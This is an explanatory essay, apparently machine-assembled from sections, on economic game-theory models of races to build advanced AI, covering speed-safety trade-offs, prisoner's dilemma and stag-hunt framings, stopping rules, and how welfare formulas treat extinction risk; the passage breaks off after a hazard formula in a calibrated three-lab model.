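# Economic Models of AI Races and the Difficulty of Accounting for Existential Risk in Mainstream Economics

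## What is an AI race, and what tools do economists bring to it?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states gain from reaching some level of artificial intelligence before their rivals do. In most economic models, the prize is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, or transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people do. Many of the people who build such systems think they also carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the models cover only extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) wrote that AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and that it may pose greater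 risks than nuclear weapons. He thought the two possibilities went together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

The people running the AI race say they would prefer a slower one. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wished for a slightly slower pace, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (World Economic Forum transcript). Amodei said they could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the competition were only between himself and Hassabis, he said, they could work it out. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea in a span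 of nine hours. Seventeen days later, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

Companies can make statements like these without giving anything up, and a leading company might welcome rules that keep newcomers out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that critics have made this complaint. OpenAI's behaviour is somewhat better evidence, because it put the company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it cited that disadvantage as a reason for common standards. The economic puzzle, which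 doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, is whether firms that care only about their own profits could all gain from going slower and still fail to do it.

Economists began modeling technological races as patent races in the late 1970s and 1980s. In these models, firms spend money on research, the first to finish wins the prize, and the worst outcome is that the losers forfeit what they spent. An AI race adds the risk of an accident that harms everyone, whoever causes it. Most models also include a speed-safety trade-off, the assumption that resources or time spent on safety slow a developer down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan attributes the trade-off to a physical constraint, since serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all use the same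 chips.

### Why extinction differs from a recession

After a recession output falls and then comes back. After a war people rebuild. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, began from this point in a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Most of economics, he argued, deals with mistakes that someone can later repair, and nobody is left to repair extinction. A lesser catastrophe that permanently ruled out recovery would belong in the same class. The lecture puts the difference into a standard formula for social welfare:

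$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here u(c) is utility, the welfare that people get from consuming an amount c in year t. The term with ρ gives less weight to welfare in later years, the integral adds up welfare over all years, and E takes the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The new survival term S equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards.

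A simple example shows what the survival term changes. If welfare is 1 unit a year forever and ρ is 2 percent, the whole future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. A depression that cuts welfare by a tenth for five years reduces that total by about half a unit, or 1 percent, while extinction tomorrow eliminates all 50 units.

The danger is usually spread over time, and economists describe it with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years leaves a 67 percent chance of survival, rather than 60 percent, because each year's 1 percent applies only to the futures in which humanity has lasted that long. With a constant hazard δ, the chance of surviving to year t is e^(−δt), so the hazard has the same effect in the formula as adding δ to ρ. In the example above, a permanent hazard of 1 percent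 a year reduces the value of the future from 50 units to 33.

Modellers have to decide where the hazard comes from. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. The choice matters for policy because a pause in training would end the danger if all of it came from training, but would leave people exposed to any danger from existing systems while safety research catches up.

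Race models use nearly the same formula from a firm's point of view, with profit in place of utility. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm adds up its future profits, giving less weight to later ones and multiplying each by the chance that disaster has not yet struck. The firm therefore counts the end of the world only as the loss of its own income, and much of the trouble in a race comes from the gap between that loss and the loss of the world itself.

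### Valuing a gamble with everyone's life

Money matters less to people as they get richer, and economists measure how fast with the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma) and also called relative risk aversion. When a person's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. The usual formula is

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

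where ū is a constant, and the logarithm of c replaces the fraction when γ is exactly 1. For any γ above 1 utility has a ceiling at ū. At γ = 2, one doubling of today's consumption already delivers half of all the extra welfare that riches could ever bring. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and every further doubling adds the same amount. In Jones's models this difference largely decides whether a society should accept a sizeable risk of extinction in return for faster growth.

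The expected utility rule for choosing between gambles is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. Someone offered a fair coin toss that will either double or halve their consumption is indifferent if γ = 1, because the two outcomes exactly balance, but refuses if γ = 2, because the loss outweighs the gain.

Ordinary choices about consumption depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to everyone's utility changes nothing. With extinction, the constant matters, because the survival term sets the utility of being dead at zero and the choice then depends on how far above zero the utility of an ordinary year of life is. Under this rule, a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth taking only if it raises survivors' utility by a little over 1 percent. Whether a given rise in income is enough therefore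 depends on people's initial level of utility.

Economists get that level from the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one expected death, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 1,000 people would pay 10,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which works out to about 250,000 dollars per year of life, or roughly six times average annual American consumption. The evidence for such figures comes from small risks to individuals, and it may not apply to a risk that everyone would die together.

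The discount rate is the yearly rate at which economists scale down future amounts to compare them with present ones. At 5 percent, 100 dollars due in fifty years counts for less than 9 dollars today. Economists discount money partly because it can earn interest in the meantime, and partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. Pure time preference, the ρ in the welfare formula, is the narrower rate at which welfare itself counts for less only because it comes later. At 2 percent, a person's welfare a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as the same welfare today. Economists and philosophers have argued for generations over whether this rate should be above zero.

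Many economists use the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation, as a guide to how people actually weigh the present against the future. A loan at 5 percent while prices rise by 3 percent earns about 2 percent in real terms. The real interest rate is an equilibrium price, the rate at which the supply of savings equals the demand for loans.

All of this requires probabilities. Leigh's lecture puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, based on long records, and an insurer can use that figure to set a premium. Extinction has no such record. Jones says his illustrative hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year are "completely made up". Gan's main case assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and he also runs a 25 percent case. The Australian Treasury lecture also cites a survey of 2,778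 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. When the probabilities themselves are unknown, economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. They can still put numbers into the formula, but it is much less clear how useful the answer is.

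### Why individual interests don't add up

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker, such as the smoke from a factory. In an AI race, the main externality is risk. If three labs have equal stakes in the industry's future and one speeds up, that lab bears a third of the extra danger to those stakes but keeps most of the competitive gain. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It understates the problem because the rest of humanity has a great deal to lose and no stake in the labs' profits. Even a deal that was ideal for all three labs could therefore be too risky for everyone else.

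Survival is also a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 billion dollars and is worth 2 billion to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 20 billion, twice the cost. But no country would pay for it alone, and each has reason to wait for the others to pay. Leigh adds that people not yet born, who on many views have the most at stake, can't contribute or vote.

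To predict what rivals will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in a game from which no player gains by changing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the idea to states that choose between racing and pausing, and it works the same way for firms. Suppose two labs earn 3 each if both go slowly and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each lab then earns more by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 against a slow rival and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. So both race and earn 2, though they could have earned 3 by going slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* used that name for the position the executives described at Davos.

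The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing is so dangerous that even a lone racer can expect a payoff of only 2.5. Going slowly is now the best reply to a slow rival, and racing is still the best reply to a fast one, so the game has two equilibria and becomes what economists call a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms face this problem when the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, while at low risk a firm continues whatever its rival does. Hassabis said at Davos that he would favour a pause if every company and country joined in, which is consistent with either game. The remedies differ, however. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma will break a promise to slow down unless they are penalised for it, whereas labs with a coordination problem mainly need good reason to believe that their rivals have slowed down too. A speed limit or safety requirement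 that binds every developer at once could work in both cases if someone can enforce it.

### How the subject developed

The literature is short. Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004, and Martin Weitzman's paper on the economics of catastrophic climate change followed in 2009. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's "Racing to the precipice", the first formal model of an AI race, appeared in a journal in 2016. Jones circulated *The A.I. Dilemma* in November 2023 and published it in 2024. In 2026, several established theorists contributed papers within a few months of each other: Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin* in July and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September), and Gan (in November). Drew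 Fudenberg had co-written one of the standard patent-race papers in 1983.

This history leaves open whether economists' tools can represent the risk and whether economists have applied them to it. Economists built the tools for losses that are small, insurable, or at least temporary, and it isn't obvious that an average over possible futures still means much when humanity goes extinct in one of them. Hassabis told the World Economic Forum audience that he was constantly surprised more professional economists weren't thinking about what happens after AGI, though he was talking mostly about jobs and the distribution of wealth. Four months later, Leigh told the Economic Society of Australia's Tasmanian branch that the profession had largely neglected human extinction. Both men spoke before most of the 2026 papers came out.

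## Why do competing developers cut safety?

A firm in an ordinary patent race can always stay out and lose nothing. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), a firm that invests more in research progresses faster on average, and its chance of finishing first is its own rate of progress divided by the sum of all firms' rates. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) model the race more like an auction, in which the highest bidder buys the earliest finishing date. Harris and Vickers (1987) let firms advance in stages and find that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

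Even in these models, the effect of an extra competitor depends on when firms pay for their research. In Loury's model, firms pay at the outset, and each invests less as rivals enter. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) describes how Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed this assumption in 1980. In their model, firms pay as they go until one succeeds, and each invests more as rivals enter.

A lab that stays out of an AI race gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so it lacks the safe option that firms have in a patent race.

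### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

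A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

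Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a lab may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than watching an equally careful rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

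$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The least capable teams therefore cut safety the most.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and s its level of safety, which is also the probability that its AI works. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its AI would work with probability at most s − Δ. Its expected payoff from conceding is s(1 − e), where e is how much less it values a rival's success than its own. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e to deter it. When the top two are almost equal in capability, the leader takes almost no precautions.

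With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such teams choose one level of safety for the average case, while informed teams cut safety when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. Knowing about rivals as well isn't always worse than knowing only about oneself. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when every team's capability is public.

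Adding teams always raises the risk when all capabilities are public, and never lowers it when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

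Armstrong's result that private information is safer than public information assumes that even a tiny lead in score is certain to win the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) adds luck to a two-player version. Players who learn that they are close still cut corners, but players who learn that they are far apart cut fewer, and the second effect dominates more as luck matters more. Armstrong's ranking holds only when small leads are close to decisive, and in less decisive races public information is often safer. I expect real AI development to depend heavily on luck, since progress can come from more chips or from an algorithm nobody anticipated, so the case for secrecy looks weak. The draft also considers the case where the loser's system can cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous, partly because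 each player relies on the other's precautions.

### How firms divide their resources

Skill isn't needed for the basic problem to appear. As an illustration, suppose each of N identical firms splits one unit of resources between speed, x, and safety, 1 − x. A firm wins with probability equal to its share of total speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster is x, and a disaster costs it only the prize. There is no cost to delay. Writing S for the combined speed of its rivals and setting the prize to 1, firm i expects

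$$\frac{x_i}{x_i+S}\,(1-x_i)$$

It picks the speed at which a little more would bring no further gain, which is the first-order condition:

$$\frac{S\,(1-x_i)}{(x_i+S)^2}=\frac{x_i}{x_i+S}$$

The left side is the benefit of a better chance of winning. The right side is the cost of a greater chance that the win ends in disaster. In a symmetric equilibrium every firm chooses the same x, so S = (N − 1)x, and the condition becomes

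$$x=\frac{N-1}{2N-1}$$

A single firm would go as slowly as it could. With two firms, each puts 33 percent into speed. With three, each puts in 40 percent, and the share approaches 50 percent as more firms enter. The chance of disaster equals this share. Each of two firms therefore expects a third of the prize, although each could expect nearly half if both went as slowly as they could.

Now suppose every firm also loses L, measured in prizes, if any firm causes a disaster. The equilibrium becomes x = (N − 1)/(2N − 1 + NL). For two firms, a loss as large as the prize lowers x from 33 to 20 percent, and a loss ten times as large lowers it to about 4 percent. If both firms counted a loss to humanity worth 1,000 prizes as their own, they would choose about 0.05 percent.

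The result is less reassuring if one firm cares only about avoiding disaster and the other cares only about the prize. The careful firm still puts 9 percent into speed, because if it put in nothing, its rival would be certain to win. The rival puts in 23 percent, and the overall chance of disaster is about 19 percent, which is well below 33 percent but still high.

A shared loss can even drop out of the decision. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, with a catastrophe that hurts both equally. Each player suffers the same loss whether it moves first or second, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. The players then deploy early even though deployment has a negative value once they allow for risk. In the N-firm example, the loss does affect the choice because a firm's own carelessness adds to the danger. How much a shared disaster deters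 a firm therefore depends on how much of it the firm thinks it can prevent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model market structure more carefully in studying how firms divide resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of doom when it arrives is higher. This result goes further than the N-firm example, in which each new firm adds its own resources.

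They also identify a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though each expects to lose on balance when AGI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 1, each firm loses 2 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whoever wins. With four equal firms, each expects a gain of 0.9/4 − 0.2, or 0.025. With five, each expects a loss of 0.02. But a firm that dropped out would expect a loss of 0.2, because it would still face the 10 percent risk from the others with no chance of winning, so it keeps racing. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, gave this explanation to her own university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), whose article connects it to AI executives who warn of catastrophe while investing billions.

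Extra resources for each firm always speed up AGI in their model. Below the critical number they lower the chance of doom on arrival, and above it they raise it. A simplified race, which isn't their exact model, suggests why. Assume that the chance of doom depends on the share of its resources that a firm gives to safety. Let A be what a firm expects, on balance, when somebody reaches AGI, let Λ be the rate at which the whole industry is approaching it, and let r be the discount rate. The value to a firm of being in the unfinished race is then

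$$U = A\,\frac{\Lambda}{r+\Lambda}$$

The more a firm would gain by winning now rather than remaining in the race, the more safety it gives up for speed. A higher U, the value of remaining in the race, therefore makes it more patient. More resources raise Λ, which brings the expected gain or loss, A, nearer. If A is positive, U rises and firms can devote a larger share of their resources to safety. If A is negative, U falls and grabbing the prize looks more urgent. At the critical number of firms, A is zero and resources don't affect U. A tax on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous.

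*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors: a contest between two is the most reckless, as long as players value the prize less than they fear the catastrophe. In the model, the least cautious player sets the risk for everyone. A more careful player who values winning at all gains by loosening its restrictions, because this improves its odds without adding danger. All players therefore end up at the same level of caution, and the player who most wants to win determines which levels can last. The reward for pulling slightly ahead of N − 1 equal rivals is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 9/100 for ten.

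Polborn gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the chance that precisely, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

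Models differ on whether adding labs raises risk because they make different assumptions about where danger originates. If it comes from whichever system is least safe, a third lab adds little risk as long as it behaves like the first two. If every lab's system could cause a disaster independently, each new lab adds another source of danger. Gan finds that in this second case each lab may slow down as more enter, but total risk still rises in his calibrated cases. I think independent sources are the more natural assumption for AI, at least while labs train different models, so I put more weight on the finding that adding labs is dangerous.

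### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

Choi and colleagues model two firms, each with an AI system that is unsafe with probability λ. Each firm can release its system now or test it privately for one period. A safe system earns a monopolist 1 per period, while an unsafe one costs it L in liability. If both firms release at the same time, they split the market and the liability. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival follows.

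Suppose λ is 10 percent, L is 10, tests catch every fault, both periods count equally, and the two systems are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe. Releasing now loses 0.1 on average in the first period, so the firms would jointly do best to wait. But if the first mover would keep 70 percent of the market, each firm does better to release whatever the other does. If its rival waits, a firm expects 0.53 from releasing and 0.45 from waiting, and if its rival releases, it expects 0.40 from releasing and 0.27 from waiting. Both firms therefore release and expect 0.40 each, although each would expect 0.45 if both waited.

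When k is 60 percent, a firm now expects a payoff of 0.45 if both firms wait and 0.44 if it releases first, so both can keep waiting. But if it expects its rival to release, it gets 0.40 by also releasing and 0.36 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call early release in this case "FOMO-driven" (fear of missing out). When tests are perfect, greater similarity between the two systems makes early release more likely because it raises the odds that both are safe and will have to compete later.

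Competition can also make firms too slow. When private tests are poor and the firms' systems are similar, each firm can learn about its own system's safety from a rival's release, so each would prefer that the other release first. Both may then hold back even though their joint profits would be higher if they released. This result assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one bad period and carry on, which fits a faulty product better than extinction. No firm can learn from a release that kills everyone, so the incentive to wait and watch is weakest for existential risks.

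### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The two versions of that release game are a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem, and commentators have argued over which describes the race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between states. Their payoffs match those in the earlier example of two labs, except that a state holding back alone gets 0 instead of 1. They argue that supporters of racing rank the outcomes wrongly because those supporters leave out much of the danger to the winner.

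A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the ranking depend on the chance of doom, q. Winning is worth W, losing costs W, doom costs D, and each side has an even chance if both build. If nobody builds, nothing happens. Building alone therefore yields (1 − q)W − qD, and this beats a mutual pause only if

$$q < \frac{W}{W+D}$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10 percent. With W = 1 and D = 9, one side's payoffs are:

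| Chance of doom | Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Build | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Build | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At 5 percent, building is better whatever the rival does, but at 20 percent it is better only if the rival also builds. Game theorists call the 20 percent case a stag hunt, a coordination game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

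Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes, argued in 2026 that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. A state that held back could not retaliate, so he thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. The formula gives a threshold of at least 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. It leaves out how bad losing would be, because a state that builds while its rival pauses won't lose.

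I think that reply is correct about the type of game but makes cooperation sound easier than it would be. Once a state doubts its rival's promise to pause, it has to consider how bad losing would be. In the 20 percent case, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 62 percent. If the chance of doom is 12 percent, just above the crossover, the threshold is 81 percent with the original payoffs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a point here. He argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because a state could break out of it quickly and gain a decisive lead.

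Pausing also may not improve safety much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the argument that alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, may need frontier models both as subjects of study and as researchers. If so, a pause would delay some of the safety work too, and q would fall more slowly than supporters of a pause hope. But they point out that racing could provoke a preventive war, which the simple game leaves out. They grant that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and think a state can influence its opponent.

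China's intentions could settle the American decision if the race is a stag hunt, but wouldn't affect it if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. If the game is a stag hunt, official American talk of winning is therefore risky in itself.

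Each player acts on its own view of the odds and the stakes, and these views can differ. A company that counts only its own ruin may regard doom as no worse than winning is good, which puts its crossover at 50 percent. A government that counts its citizens' lives would have a much lower crossover. Two governments with the same stakes can also disagree about the danger. If one puts the chance of doom at 5 percent, it will build whatever its rival does. The rival may put the chance at 20 percent and prefer a mutual pause, but once it expects the other to build, it does better by building too.

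## When would rivals stop racing?

A government or company that expects its rival to build AGI will often build too, but over months or years it can watch what the rival does, respond, and change its mind about whether the rival would ever hold back. One-shot models leave this out because each team chooses its level of safety once, without seeing anyone else's choice. Economists need a model that runs through time to study how far a race would go before one side stopped, and whether the other side would notice and follow.

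### Two firms that watch each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk depends only on the technology of the firm in front, so a firm that stops alone does nothing to reduce it. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they go on earning from what they have built.

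The decision to stop comes down to two percentages. Suppose another month of progress would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of destroying them. The firm should carry on, and should stop only when the monthly risk reaches 2 percent. Its discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of profits. For two firms that have both reached technology t, the condition for stopping is

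$$\left.\frac{\partial \log \pi(t_1,t_2)}{\partial t_1}\right|_{t_1=t_2=t}\le\ \lambda(t)$$

where π is the first firm's profit and λ is the hazard rate. The left side is the proportional gain from the firm's own progress, with the rival's technology held fixed. A firm that reasons this way acts as if its rival were about to stop, and it keeps being wrong. It therefore overestimates what progress will earn it.

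The race ends no later than the first date at which the condition holds, and the proof works backwards. If one firm has already stopped, the other really does face a frozen rival, so it stops too when that date arrives. A firm that stops on that date therefore knows that the other will see it and stop at once, leaving them level and safe. Continuing can't be better, because more progress wouldn't be worth the risk even against a frozen rival, and the actual rival would be advancing too. The argument extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops leaves a smaller group with the same decision.

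Before the ceiling, a firm that sees its rival stop wants to continue for a while to build a lead, so the two can't settle on stopping together before then. There is also a floor, the point where a monopolist (a firm whose rival never made any progress) would stop. In this model, further progress is worth at least as much to a firm when its rival is more advanced, so the last firm still racing always goes at least as far as the monopolist would.

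One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart these points can be. Treat the model's unit of time as a year. Two level firms each gain from their own progress at a rate of 80 percent a year: 30 percent because the prize grows and 50 percent because they take market share from the rival. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent. Their formulas then give:

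| | Progress stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms commit to the joint date that suits them best | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 years | 78% |

With these numbers, both firms stop at the ceiling in one equilibrium. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that perfect information about a rival limits a race without making it safe, or even profitable by the firms' own standards. Each firm factors in the market share it would take by advancing, but neither takes any when both advance.

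### Slow news and low trust

A lab can halt a training run without anyone outside noticing, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival learns of a stop only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's progress can still ruin it. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster is certain becomes an equilibrium. Equilibria in which both firms stop in time still exist.

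In the numerical example, racing firms would last one period on average before disaster, but racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach its rival. A safe future is worth more than eight times as much to a firm as continued racing, so it will stop even if its rival probably won't hear in time. When news travels quickly, every equilibrium ends the race. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so they may overrun the ceiling while each waits for the other, but the shorter the delay, the smaller the possible overrun, roughly in proportion.

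Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be an irrational type that never stops, whatever it sees. If the chance that the rival is rational is low enough, every equilibrium is a race to certain disaster, because any firm that stopped would probably stop alone. At intermediate trust, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium and never stop in another. At high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level needed for high trust, that chance is at most a quarter.

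Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can make coordination harder when trust is intermediate. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, and each would soon learn whether the other had stopped, each may prefer to keep going until it has confirmation. The plan fails if both firms wait this way. Very fast detection helps again, because a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, firms can coordinate on stopping if the average detection delay is above about 2.3 periods or below about 0.6. Between those delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

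An 8 percent chance is enough in this example only because the hazard is twice the gain from progress. Firms need more trust in a less dangerous race. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent a year, a firm's own progress adds 8 percent a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 4 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent, and news takes a year on average to arrive. By the same formulas, disaster is then certain if each firm thinks its rival is less than 31 percent likely to be rational.

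### Pausing, resuming and living with the danger

Fudenberg and Koh's first model may overstate the appeal of stopping, because it assumes that stopping ends the danger completely. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a firm bears the current hazard either way, and continuing adds only the increase in hazard that further progress brings. The firm then stops when its proportional gain from progress falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it grows, and r is the discount rate. With a 5 percent discount rate and a hazard that rises by half a percentage point a year, that threshold is 8.3 percent when the hazard is 1 percent and 3.3 percent when it is 10 percent. A firm that gains 5 percent a year from progress would stop in the first case and continue in the second, because the higher hazard leaves it a shorter expected future to protect.

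Real labs can also resume after a pause. In their sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm change its speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. In the model, there is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, existing systems are dangerous even during a pause.

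Suppose that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. If racing carries a constant hazard below 5 percent a year, both are better off racing, and neither would keep to a slower pace. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 10 points of growth. At hazards between 5 and 10 percent, either racing or keeping pace can therefore be an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 10 percent, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the rival is not. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds because firms give up less by waiting for it.

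Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. AI firms often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released, so a rival may not see a breach until deployment. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 12 percent, firms facing a 7 percent hazard could keep pace with safety if the gap between building and deploying was under about 6.5 years. At a hazard of 5.5 percent, the limit would be about 1.5 years. Secrecy weakens restraint most when firms are only slightly better off cooperating.

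### How much slower would labs go together?

Gan uses a model of three labs to estimate how much competition might add to the speed and risk of AI development. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power, or compute, to devote to capability research, so the labs can't react to each other as the race unfolds. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

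Compute doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as models improve, but it has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Each lab also spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, which builds up knowledge that protects against every later model. A year of this work cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If F is capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises and M is safety knowledge, the hazard is

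$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-M}$$

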